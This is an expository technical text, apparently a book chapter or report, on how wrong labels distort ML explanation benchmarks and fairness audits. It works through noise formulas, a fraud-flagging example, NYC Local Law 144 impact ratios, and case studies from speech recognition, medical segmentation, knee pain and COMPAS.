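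Even on synthetic data, an explanation may differ from the true rule because the model did not learn that rule. In another set-up, two features mattered equally, but the random forest gave them importance scores of 0.69 and 0.31 with all labels correct. Its accuracy was only 85%, so it had not fully learned the rule, and an accurate explanation of the forest could differ from the rule. A researcher has to check that the model follows the rule before using the rule to grade the explanation method.

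Researchers also have to define the correct importance of each feature. Ayad and colleagues multiply a feature's importance by the share of flipped labels, which makes it twice as important at 50% errors as at 25%. This can't be right, because at 50% the feature no longer helps to predict the labels. The multiplier should be one when all labels are correct and zero at 50% errors, as 1 − e0 − e1 is.

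Synthetic data is most useful for isolating a cause. Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark for concept bottleneck models from pictures of 7,680 fictional robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. Researchers choose the rule and can change the quality of the concept labels while keeping everything else the same, so any resulting drop in performance is due to the labels. In the team's second benchmark, models classify completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. A board is valid only if 27 concepts are true, one for each row, column and block. A network that makes independent mistakes on 1% of the concepts will reject about 24% of valid boards.

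A method that credits an irrelevant feature in a simple synthetic example with known answers can't be trusted to avoid this on hospital records, and even one that passes the test may still fail on images or text, where features overlap and the model is more complex. Some benchmarks cited by Haufe and colleagues come closer to real problems by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans.

The label errors in these tests are also usually random flips, which resemble the mistakes of a tired annotator more than those of a biased one. A more relevant test would keep the rule that determines the true labels unchanged and add errors mainly where a certain cue appears, as in the slang example. Its designers would have to decide what counts as a correct explanation, because a method that describes the model should assign importance to the cue, while a method that is supposed to reveal what determines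 the true label should not.

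## How label error changes fairness metrics

Fairness metrics, like explanation methods, differ in whether they use labels, and those that do use them in different ways.

| Metric | What an auditor compares between groups | Role of the observed label |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of people whom the model selects or flags | None |
| True positive rate | Share of people labelled positive whom the model flags | Decides who is in the calculation |
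| False positive rate | Share of people labelled negative whom the model flags | Decides who is in the calculation |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are labelled positive | Serves as the outcome |
| Calibration | Share of people with a given score who are labelled positive | Serves as the outcome |

A wrong label puts a person in the wrong denominator for a true or false positive rate. For predictive value and calibration, the calculation includes the right people but uses the wrong outcome for some of them.

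### Local Law 144: an audit without labels

New York City requires an audit that uses no labels. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines the calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the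 median of all applicants.

US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law requires no specific action based on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

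An auditor who follows this procedure doesn't have to decide which applicants would have done the job well. This helps in hiring because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers may be biased when they rate the people who were hired. Errors in those ratings can't distort the impact ratio, although a tool trained on the ratings may have learned the errors.

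The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool works. Selecting applicants by lottery would produce impact ratios close to 1. One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor can calculate its impact ratios without asking what culture fit means or whether the score measures it.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened with online games. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the team analysed each position separately, 10.6% had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The city's guidance allows an audit to pool data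 from several employers and job types, which can hide such positions.

A more detailed breakdown would still not show whether the labels were right. To train a model for a position, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones, so the observed label was whether someone already had the job. If the true label is whether a person could do the job well, some of the random profiles were probably false negatives. An employer that had hired few people from some group would have supplied few positive examples from it, while capable members of the group could still be among the negative ones. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics aims to remove adverse impact from each model. This can bring selection rates closer together without making the label a better measure of ability.

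Label-free audits still require data on each person's group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published under Local Law 144. Most reported no impact ratios that suggested a violation of the four-fifths rule, but many applicants had not given their race or sex, and the missing data could often have concealed a violation.

### From true rates to observed rates

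The effect of label errors can be calculated for metrics that use labels. Suppose a program flags benefit claimants for suspected fraud, and the labels come from investigators' findings. In one group, a share π of claimants committed fraud. Investigators miss a share e1 of the fraudulent cases and wrongly find fraud in a share e0 of the honest claimants. TPR and FPR are the program's true positive and false positive rates measured against the truth.

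We also assume that label errors are independent of the prediction given the true label. For example, investigators are equally likely to mislabel an honest claimant whether or not the program flagged that person.

The people with a positive label then consist of guilty claimants whom the investigators caught, a share π(1 − e1) of the group, and honest claimants whom they wrongly accused, a share (1 − π)e0. The program flags the guilty ones at the rate TPR and the honest ones at the rate FPR. Dividing the flagged people by everyone with a positive label gives

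observed TPR = [π(1 − e1) × TPR + (1 − π)e0 × FPR] / [π(1 − e1) + (1 − π)e0].

The people with a negative label are guilty claimants whom the investigators missed and honest claimants whom they cleared, so

observed FPR = [πe1 × TPR + (1 − π)(1 − e0) × FPR] / [πe1 + (1 − π)(1 − e0)].

Both observed rates are weighted averages of the true rates. If the program is better than chance, label errors can therefore only lower its observed true positive rate and raise its observed false positive rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) has a simpler formula, because the flagged people stay the same and only their outcomes change:

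observed PPV = (1 − e1) × PPV + e0 × (1 − PPV).

The effect of label error on measured error rates depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a program's true positive rate is 0.80, its false positive rate is 0.10, and investigators wrongly accuse 10% of honest people. If 30% of a group committed fraud, the observed true positive rate is 0.67. If only 3% did, it is 0.27, because most people with a positive label are then honest. Two groups with different fraud rates can therefore show a large disparity even when the program and the investigators have the same error rates for both.

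Wang and colleagues use the opposite assumption, that the prediction is independent of the true label given the observed one. If investigators never miss fraud, the observed true positive rate is the real one under their formula. In the example with 30% fraud, the formula would give 0.67 instead of 0.80. An auditor correcting for label errors has to know which assumption a formula makes.

### Two gaps that do not exist

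Two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 300 people who committed fraud. In both groups, the program flags 240 of the 300 guilty people and 70 of the 700 honest ones, so its actual true positive rate is 0.80 and its actual false positive rate is 0.10. Group A's labels are all correct.

In the first case, investigators wrongly label 10% of the honest people in group B as fraudulent. That adds 70 people to the 300 with a positive label. The program flags only 7 of these 70, so its observed true positive rate is (240 + 7)/370, or 0.668. The program seems to catch fraud 13 percentage points less often in group B than in group A, although the actual rates are equal. If the developer responded by lowering the threshold for group B, the program would flag more of that group's honest claimants.

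In the second case, investigators accuse no honest people but miss 20% of the guilty people in group B, or 60 people. These people are labeled negative, but the program correctly flagged 48 of them. Its observed false positive rate in group B is (70 + 48)/(700 + 60), or 0.155. The program seems to accuse honest people in group B more than one and a half times as often as in group A, but the 48 extra false positives are guilty people. Raising the threshold to remove them would cause the program to miss more guilty people.

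Each kind of label error affects only one of the two rates here. If investigators make both kinds, both rates change. Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, give an example in which a classifier's true positive rate is 0.75 in both groups on the true labels, but 0.64 in one group and 0.50 in the other on the observed labels. They also say the classifier satisfies equalized odds on the true labels. Their counts don't support that, because the false positive rates on those labels are 0.67 and 0.17.

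### A gap that label errors hide

In the third case, the program really treats the groups differently. It still catches 240 of the 300 guilty people in group B, but it flags 140 of the 700 honest ones, so its false positive rate for group B is 0.20, twice the rate for group A. Investigators wrongly conclude that 70 of those 140 people committed fraud, and they make no other mistakes.

The 70 wrongly accused people now have a positive label, so the program's decision to flag them counts as correct. Of the 630 people who still have a negative label, the program flagged 70. The observed false positive rate is therefore 70/630, or 0.111, and the ten-point gap appears to be about one point.

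| Group | True positive rate, true / observed | False positive rate, true / observed | Positive predictive value, true / observed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 31% |
| B, first case | 0.80 / 0.668 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.774 / 0.797 | 31% |
| B, second case | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.155 | 0.774 / 0.619 | 31% |
| B, third case | 0.80 / 0.838 | 0.20 / 0.111 | 0.632 / 0.816 | 38% |

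Other metrics are misleading in the third case too. The program's flags appear more reliable for group B than for group A, but they are actually less reliable for group B. Its accuracy appears to be 87% in both groups, although it is really 80% in group B.

Investigators wrongly accuse 70 of 700 honest people in the first and third cases, so e0 is 10% in both. These errors create a disparity when they are unrelated to the program's decisions and hide one when they fall on people the program also wrongly flagged. An auditor who knows only e0 and e1 can't tell which is happening. The formulas for the observed rates don't apply to the third case, because its label errors depend on the program's decisions.

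In the third case, the program flags 38% of group B and 31% of group A, a difference an audit can measure without labels. But the program would also flag 38% of group B if 400 of its members had committed fraud and the true rates were 0.80 and 0.10, as in group A. An audit without labels therefore can't determine whether the difference comes from more false accusations or more fraud. It might not even report a problem, because the program passes 62% of group B and 69% of group A, an impact ratio of 0.90.

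### Why a model can look fair on the labels it learned from

When the same investigators label a model's training data and its audit data, the audit can easily miss some of the model's errors. Suppose the investigators tend to suspect honest people who move house often, and frequent moves are more common in group B. The model learns from their findings to flag frequent movers. In the audit data, the investigators will wrongly accuse some of the same honest people the model flags, so the audit will count those flags as correct.

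In the extreme case, the program reproduces every one of the investigators' findings. Its observed true positive rate is 1 and its observed false positive rate is 0 in every group, so the audit finds no disparity. Its actual false positive rate in each group is e0 and its actual true positive rate is 1 − e1, the same as the investigators', so the program has exactly their bias and the audit can't detect any of it.

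Less extreme cases depend on how the mistakes overlap. If investigators miss no fraud, let h be the share of the program's false alarms that they also label as fraud, and k the share of the honest people it passes whom they label as fraud. Then

observed FPR = FPR(1 − h) / [FPR(1 − h) + (1 − FPR)(1 − k)].

If h and k are equal, label errors do not change the false positive rate. The third case has h = 0.5 and k = 0. An overlap can also occur when investigators know whom the program flagged, since people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion.

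A disparity in error rates can remain visible even when a classifier is trained on biased labels. At a threshold of 0.3, the earlier slang filter hides 84% of group B's harmless comments and 36% of group A's. Measured against the annotators' labels, these false positive rates are 80% and 33%. Most of the disparity is still visible because the annotators wrongly marked only some of the harmless comments containing the slang word, while the filter hides them all.

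Anchlia and Choi tested such audits on synthetic data, where they knew the true labels. They trained four models and measured each one's accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between the groups:

| Model | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, observed labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on true labels | 72.1% | 61.3% | 0.197 | 0.041 |
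| Logistic regression trained on observed labels | 60.6% | 64.2% | 0.494 | 0.445 |
| Trained on observed labels with an equalized odds constraint | 66.2% | 63.5% | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| Trained on reweighted observed labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 0.052 | 0.020 |

Measuring against the observed labels understated the gap for all four models, but by very different amounts. The ordinary model trained on those labels still looked very unfair, and it matched only 64% of them. The gap was most understated for the model trained on true labels, so label errors can hide a disparity even when the model didn't learn those errors.

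Measuring accuracy on the observed labels can also mislead anyone choosing between models. On those labels, the model trained on true labels appeared to be the least accurate of the four, when it was actually the most accurate.

### Calibration within groups

Ordinary training favours calibration more than equal error rates. In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) study group sufficiency, which requires a given score to correspond to the same share of positives in every group. They cite an earlier result that limits how far a model can depart from group sufficiency. The limit shrinks as the model's loss approaches the lowest possible value. A model trained well on biased labels therefore tends to look equally calibrated across groups when measured against those labels.

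Zhang and colleagues prove that this appearance is misleading under two conditions. First, label errors depend only on the true class and the group, so within a group, annotators are no more likely to err on one kind of positive case than on another. Second, the labels retain enough information to recover the true rates from the observed ones. With two classes, this requires that e0 + e1 not equal 1 in any group.

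The two-class result follows from the earlier formula for learned probabilities, applied to people in one group with the same score s. If the score is calibrated on the observed labels, a share s of these people have a positive label. Solving the formula for the true share gives

P(Y*=1 | s) = (s − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1).

If the group has any label errors, scores that are calibrated on the observed labels are miscalibrated on the true ones, except at s = e0/(e0 + e1).

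Suppose the fraud program's scores are calibrated against the investigators' findings in both groups. In group A, where the findings are correct, 40% of people with a score of 0.40 committed fraud. In group B, the share is 33% if investigators wrongly accuse 10% of honest people, and 50% if they miss 20% of guilty people. An audit that relies on the findings would miss this difference and report that a score of 0.40 means the same in both groups.

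If the label error rates e0 and e1 are the same in every group, equal calibration on the observed labels carries over to the true labels. The scores may still be wrong, but a single correction can fix them for every group. Equalized odds carries over less easily, since the groups should also have the same share of members whose true label is positive. If the error rates differ between two groups and a score is calibrated on the observed labels in both, at most one score value can correspond to the same share of truly positive members in both groups.

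The paper also gives a formula for the size of the calibration gap. The formula uses an average of the groups' error rates weighted by group size, which works when the error rates are equal. Otherwise, the weights should reflect how many people from each group have a given score and true class, so comparing the groups directly is safer, as in the fraud example.

Zhang and colleagues added errors to one group's labels and compared ordinary models trained on the altered labels with models trained on correct ones. At each score, they compared a group's true share of positives with the overall share, then averaged the differences. On the Adult income data, the errors more than doubled this average, from 0.013 to 0.029. AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people, fell only from 0.919 to 0.899, so someone who checked only AUC could easily have missed the change.

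Label errors can also create an apparent conflict between fairness metrics. When groups have different shares of positives, a score generally can't be equally calibrated and have equal error rates across groups. In the first fraud case, 30% of each group committed fraud, but 37% of group B was labeled as fraud. An auditor could wrongly accept the gap in true positive rates as an unavoidable result of more fraud in group B.

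The calibration result may not hold when label errors depend on something other than class and group. In the slang example, annotators wrongly mark 20% of group B's harmless comments as toxic and 5% of group A's, because the slang word is more common in group B. Yet a score of 0.40 corresponds to a true toxicity rate of 20% in both groups, so the filter satisfies group sufficiency even on the true labels. The harm falls mainly on group B because more of its comments receive inflated scores. The filter's average score exceeds the true share of toxic comments by 10 percentage points in group B and 2.5 points in group A.

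## Audits whose result depended on the labels

The fraud examples show how wrong labels can make a fair program look unfair or hide unfairness in a program. To find out whether this happens in real audits, researchers need two sets of labels for the same cases, with good reason to trust one set more. They run a model once and score the same output against each set, so any change in the disparity comes from the labels.

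### Transcripts that corrected the speakers

In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested whether speech recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft work equally well for urban and rural speakers in India. An earlier audit of five American companies' systems, by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), had found average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Mishra and Gorana recorded conversational English from 112 high school and college students, all of whom spoke it as a second language. Freelance transcribers wrote the reference transcripts, which served as the labels.

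The word error rate compares the service's text with the reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, missing and added words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

The services did much worse for rural students than for urban ones when measured against the raw transcripts. The researchers then corrected the transcripts in two rounds. In the first, they restored the speakers' own wording where transcribers had fixed the grammar or paraphrased. In the second, they added filler words such as "umm" and words that speakers had broken off. The urban–rural gap disappeared, and the average word error rate ended close to 0.1.

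Rural students more often misplaced articles, used wrong prepositions and left sentences incomplete. The transcribers, who came from urban areas, corrected these despite instructions not to. Suppose a student says "I am go to market" and the service writes exactly that. If the transcriber writes "I am going to the market", the service's measured error rate is 33% (one substituted word and one missing word out of six), although it made no errors. The service would appear to work better for a student who said the standard sentence, because the transcriber would have nothing to correct.

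The evidence is limited because the paper shows the gap only in a chart, without a significance test, and doesn't report whether the people who corrected the transcripts knew which speakers were rural. The result also doesn't show that the American gap had the same cause.

Whether the raw transcripts were wrong depends on what the service is for. A researcher studying how people speak needs every word as spoken. Someone dictating a letter may prefer the corrected sentence, and for that use the services really would do worse for rural speakers. Mishra and Gorana ask "Whose labels are better?" and accept that label quality is partly a normative question.

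### Tumour outlines by experts and by a program

In medical image segmentation, a model marks which parts of a scan belong to a structure such as a tumour. The label is an outline instead of a class. A common score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels inside both outlines, FP those inside only the model's, and FN those inside only the label's. If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, Dice is 0.8.

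Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. Each scan has two outlines of the tumour, one from a group of 16 expert radiologists and one from a program that other researchers had trained on different data. Parikh and colleagues trained a new model with 349 patients from each of three age groups and scored its outlines against both sets of labels:

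| | Automated labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice, age 40 or under | 0.694 | 0.730 |
| Average Dice, age 40 to 55 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| Average Dice, age 55 or over | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Gap between youngest and oldest groups | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Impact ratio, youngest to oldest group | 0.815 | 0.871 |

The model did worse for younger patients on both sets of labels, but the gap looked 40% larger on the automated ones. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. The program that produced the automated labels was also less accurate for younger patients. Its outlines reached a Dice score above 0.8 for them only about 70% as often as for the oldest group, an impact ratio of about 0.7. Its errors lowered the model's measured score by 0.036 for the youngest patients and by 0.020 for the oldest.

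The size of the gap is uncertain even on the expert labels. Scores vary so much between patients that a 95% confidence interval around the gap of 0.040 runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. The increase to 0.056 may be more certain than this interval suggests, because both gaps come from the same predictions, but the paper doesn't test the increase.

The team also trained a model on the automated labels and scored it against the expert ones. The gap was 0.066, and the impact ratio fell to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Average Dice was 0.051 lower for the youngest patients and 0.025 lower for the oldest than with the model trained on expert labels. The automated labels therefore exaggerated the disparity when used for testing and probably worsened it when used for training.

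Another experiment is a reason to be cautious about the second of these effects. The researchers replaced some expert labels in the training data with automated ones, but only where experts had rated the automated outline as good and it closely matched the expert outline. The gap was 0.042 in one version and 0.057 in the other. The researchers describe the gap as stable, although 0.057 is higher than the 0.056 they treat as inflated elsewhere. Retraining may therefore change the gap noticeably even when the labels hardly change. The impact ratio was steadier, at 0.89 and 0.88, so its fall to 0.79 is better evidence of harm from the automated labels.

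Even the expert labels may not give the true gap. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide the edge of a tumour from radiologists as well as from programs. If the experts outline tumours less accurately in younger patients, their errors could account for some of the remaining 0.040 gap.

### Labels made by a similar model

The automated labels for the breast scans came from a program trained on separate data. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied labels much more closely related to the model under audit. The task was to outline the vertebrae and discs in 1,254 neck MRI scans from Duke University. Radiologists reviewed and corrected the labels for about 40% of the scans. The dataset's makers then trained a model on those labels and used it to label the rest.

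No scan had both expert and machine labels, so Juni and colleagues trained a model on expert labels only and used its output as machine labels for 76 test scans that already had expert labels. They then audited another model, trained on a mixture of expert and machine labels, against both sets of test labels. For each set, they ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age.

| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
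|---|---|---|
| Average Dice | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Difference between best and worst age groups (medians) | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Impact ratio for age | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| p-value for age, corrected for multiple tests | 0.27 | 0.026 |
| Significant results out of 63 | 0 | 11 |

The model appeared almost eight points more accurate on the machine labels. It had learned from some of the same expert labels as the model that produced the machine labels, so the two tended to make the same mistakes, and the audit counted those mistakes as correct.

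With the machine labels, the impact ratio rose to a perfect 1.000 and the age difference shrank by more than three quarters, but the age difference became statistically significant. Juni and colleagues call this "false confidence", in contrast to the "false magnitude" in the breast scans. They attribute it to the smaller spread of scores, which made a tiny difference easier to detect.

The smaller spread can't be the whole explanation, because the age difference shrank by about as much as the spread did. The significance test uses only the order of the scores, so the p-value would have stayed the same if every score had moved proportionally towards 1. The machine labels must also have changed the order so that it followed age more closely. One possible reason is that human outlines vary from scan to scan in ways unrelated to age, while the two models' outlines vary together.

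The change from 0 to 11 significant results also makes the reversal look larger than it was. All 11 are age comparisons that use overlapping groups and similar scores, so they are not independent. With the expert labels, the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction for multiple tests, so the age difference was already close to significant.

A separate audit of 228 test scans used the labels supplied with the dataset, two thirds of which were machine-made. None of the 63 tests was significant. Mixing two kinds of label may have added enough variation to hide the age difference, but the result shows that machine labels don't always produce false confidence.

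The age difference itself is probably real. Scores were lowest for patients aged 60 or over on both sets of labels, and the neck becomes harder to outline as its bones and discs degenerate. But the difference is small, and every age group scored above 0.89 even on the expert labels. The audit could easily have missed a difference by race, since only about 20 of the 76 patients were Black. All the scans came from one institution.

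### When the model learns the labels' mistakes

In a controlled experiment, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how the same kind of label error can first exaggerate a disparity and then hide it. They used 30,000 photographs of faces with labelled outlines. They left the men's outlines alone and shrank a chosen share of the women's, then trained a model on the result. The score was intersection over union, which measures how much two outlines overlap. The table shows how many percentage points lower the model scored for women than for men:

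| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap on the altered labels | Gap on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

When half of the women's outlines were altered, auditing against the altered labels made the gap look twice as large as it was. When three quarters were altered, the audit missed 7 of the gap's 17 points. An auditor with only the altered labels would have concluded that the second model was slightly fairer than the first, although its real gap was three times as large.

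The likely reason is that the model learned more of the error when more of the labeled outlines were wrong. When half were wrong, the model still drew most women's faces at close to the right size, so its outlines didn't match the shrunken labels. When most were wrong, it learned to draw women's faces too small, and the audit counted its outlines as correct.

The paper attributes the difference mainly to the direction of the errors. It reports that enlarged outlines make a gap look too big and shrunken outlines make it look too small. When half the outlines were enlarged, the gap was 8.3 points on the altered labels and 1.7 on the original ones. But in the paper's own figures, shrunken outlines sometimes made the gap look too big and sometimes too small, so direction can't be the only cause. The errors were artificial and larger than many annotators would make, so the percentages at which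 the result reversed may not apply to other datasets.

### Two measures of a damaged knee

Radiologists' grades of knee X-rays may be accurate by their own definition and still leave out something important. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis in the United States report more pain than other patients, and most of this difference remains among patients with the same X-ray grade. This could suggest causes outside the knee, such as stress, or damage that the grades don't capture. The grading system dates from 1957 and was developed in white British populations, so it could miss kinds of damage that are more common in other groups.

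To test this, researchers used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-term American study. They trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, on a scale where 100 means no pain, and used its predictions as a new measure of severity. They then compared the two measures on 1,295 patients whose X-rays the network had not seen:

| Groups compared | Difference in pain | After accounting for radiologists' grades | After accounting for the network's score |
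|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain (95% confidence interval: 3% to 16%), and the network's score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). If doctors offered knee replacements to patients with severe pain and severe damage, measuring damage by the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

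In this comparison, the researchers changed the training label from a doctor's grade to the patient's own report, much as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with chronic conditions, whereas the other comparisons scored a single model against two sets of labels. Reported pain isn't a perfect label for knee damage either, because it also reflects mood, stress and how people use the scale. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

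A network trained on reported pain could also have learned signs in the X-ray that have nothing to do with damage. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, used X-rays from the same collection to train models that predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Neither habit is visible in a knee X-ray, so the models had used other patterns in the images that correlated with the answers. A pain model might similarly detect signs of a patient's race and use them to predict more pain. It would then appear to explain the racial difference in pain without having found any damage.

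The pain researchers checked whether their network was merely detecting race. Within each racial group, it still predicted pain better than the grades did, which it could not have done by detecting race alone. They also trained a version without any Black patients, which could hardly have learned to associate signs of race with Black patients' pain. That version still reduced the racial difference in pain by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grades did.

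The researchers conclude that diverse data helped the network find damage that the grades miss. Signs of race could also explain part of the improvement from 2.3 to 4.9. A cautious reading is that the grades miss a physical cause for at least a fifth of the racial difference in pain, and perhaps two fifths.

### Flipping labels at random

Researchers can also create a second set of labels by adding errors to a good one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in census, credit and online comment data. They measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, separately for the largest and smallest group in each dataset.

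In the first experiment, the team changed only the test labels. In a task that predicted income, flipping 10% of them changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In the second, the team kept the test labels the same and trained new models on flipped labels. In both experiments, the smallest group's calibration error changed, on average, 1.5 times as much as the largest group's for the same rate of label error. Even a 5% error rate in the training labels could noticeably change the results for small groups.

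For training, Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group has too few correct examples left for the model to learn from. The test result is harder to explain. If a model is right about a share a of some cases and a share f of their labels is flipped, its measured accuracy becomes

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

If a model is 90% accurate and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, its expected measured accuracy is 82%, regardless of group size. Group size affects only the random variation around this figure, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points for 100 people and 0.4 for 10,000. Part of the larger effect on small groups may therefore be due to chance. The model's initial accuracy or calibration can also differ between groups, which affects the percentage change.

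The team also tested three training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. They inverted 30% of the images in a set of photographs to create an artificial minority group. The methods kept calibration steady for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority suffered even when few labels were wrong. A developer who checked only the overall result could conclude that such a method had solved the problem when it had mainly helped the larger group. The test used only one dataset, and the groups were not groups of people.

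Random flips are a poor model of many real label errors, as Adebayo and colleagues partly acknowledge. They warn that real errors may damage training less than their experiments suggest, but the harm to fairness may be greater. Random flips affect every group at the same rate and in both directions, while annotators may make one kind of mistake about one group. When Ceccon and colleagues changed only the disadvantaged group's positive labels, a model that could recognise the group learned to give its members worse predictions.

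Random flips also can't reproduce the most misleading feature of the spine and face audits, which was that the labels and the model shared mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues flipped either the training labels or the test labels and left the other set alone, but the same annotators or program often produce both. Flipping test labels at random makes a model that is right more often than not look less accurate on average, while labels that repeat the model's mistakes make it look more accurate than it is.

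### Created, exaggerated or hidden

| Case | Less reliable labels | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, urban and rural | Raw transcripts | Created a gap that disappeared with corrected transcripts |
| Breast tumours, by age | Automated outlines | Increased the gap from 0.040 to 0.056 |
| Neck scans, by age | Outlines from a similar model | Reduced the gap from 0.027 to 0.006 but made it significant |
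| Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | Altered outlines | Increased the gap from 5.5 to 11.4 points |
| Faces, three quarters shrunk | Altered outlines | Reduced the gap from 17.0 to 10.0 points |
| Knee pain, by race | Radiologists' grades | Hid a physical cause of part of the difference in pain |

The results fit the pattern in the fraud examples, although most of these audits used other scores. The raw transcripts and automated breast outlines contained mistakes that the audited models didn't make, so the models looked worse for the group whose labels had more of those mistakes. With the neck scans and the second set of altered faces, the model shared the labels' mistakes, so the disparity looked smaller than it was.

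An auditor can check whether the routine labels contain the same mistakes the model makes by getting expert labels for a small sample from each group and scoring the model against both sets of labels. The model scored lower on the automated labels than on the expert ones for the breast scans, but higher for the neck scans. A higher score on the routine labels suggests that they contain the model's mistakes, so a small disparity measured with them is weak evidence of fairness. Juni and colleagues add that much less variation in the scores on the routine labels is another warning sign.

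None of these studies found a large, real disparity that ordinary annotators' mistakes had hidden completely. The face experiment is the clearest case of a hidden disparity, but its label errors were artificial. Real cases would be hard to find, because auditors usually have a reason to pay for better labels only when they see a suspicious gap. Sometimes better labels don't exist. Nobody has a full record of which defendants in the Compas data reoffended without being arrested, so an auditor can only ask how much label error it would take to change the result.

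## What an audit can conclude when true labels are unknown

An auditor without the true labels can still learn about the true disparity, but only by adding something to the observed labels, and each addition relies on an assumption.

| Approach | What the auditor adds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A limit on how many labels are wrong | The limit is right |
| Correction | The error rates e1 and e0 for each group | The rates are accurate, and errors don't depend on the prediction once the true class is fixed |
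| Gold sample | Careful labels for randomly chosen cases in each group | The gold labels are correct |
| Paired audit | Pairs of cases that differ only in the protected attribute | Nothing else that matters differs within a pair |

### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

An audit can only calculate bounds from the Compas data on reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the Compas scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records. Its report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, Compas had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

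Critics, including the program's developer, replied that the scores predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. Many people concluded from the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that the gap in error rates resulted only from Black defendants' higher rearrest rate.

Both sides treated rearrest as ground truth. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out that rearrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing makes little difference to the racial gap in arrests.

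Fogliato and colleagues use α to denote the share of all white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. For simplicity, they assume that nobody was arrested for a crime they didn't commit and that every Black reoffender was arrested. They call these assumptions implausible and show in a supplement how to drop the second.

### Bounds on the true error rates

Take the four cells of a group's confusion matrix as shares of the group. Let a be the share with no new arrest and a low rating, b no new arrest and a high rating, c a new arrest and a low rating, and d a new arrest and a high rating. ("High" here includes medium.) Hidden reoffenders are in a or b but belong in c or d. The auditor doesn't know how they divide between low and high ratings, so the bounds come from the two extremes:

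(b − α)/(a + b − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ b/(a + b − α)

c/(c + d + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (c + α)/(c + d + α)

d/(b + d) ≤ true positive predictive value ≤ (d + α)/(b + d)

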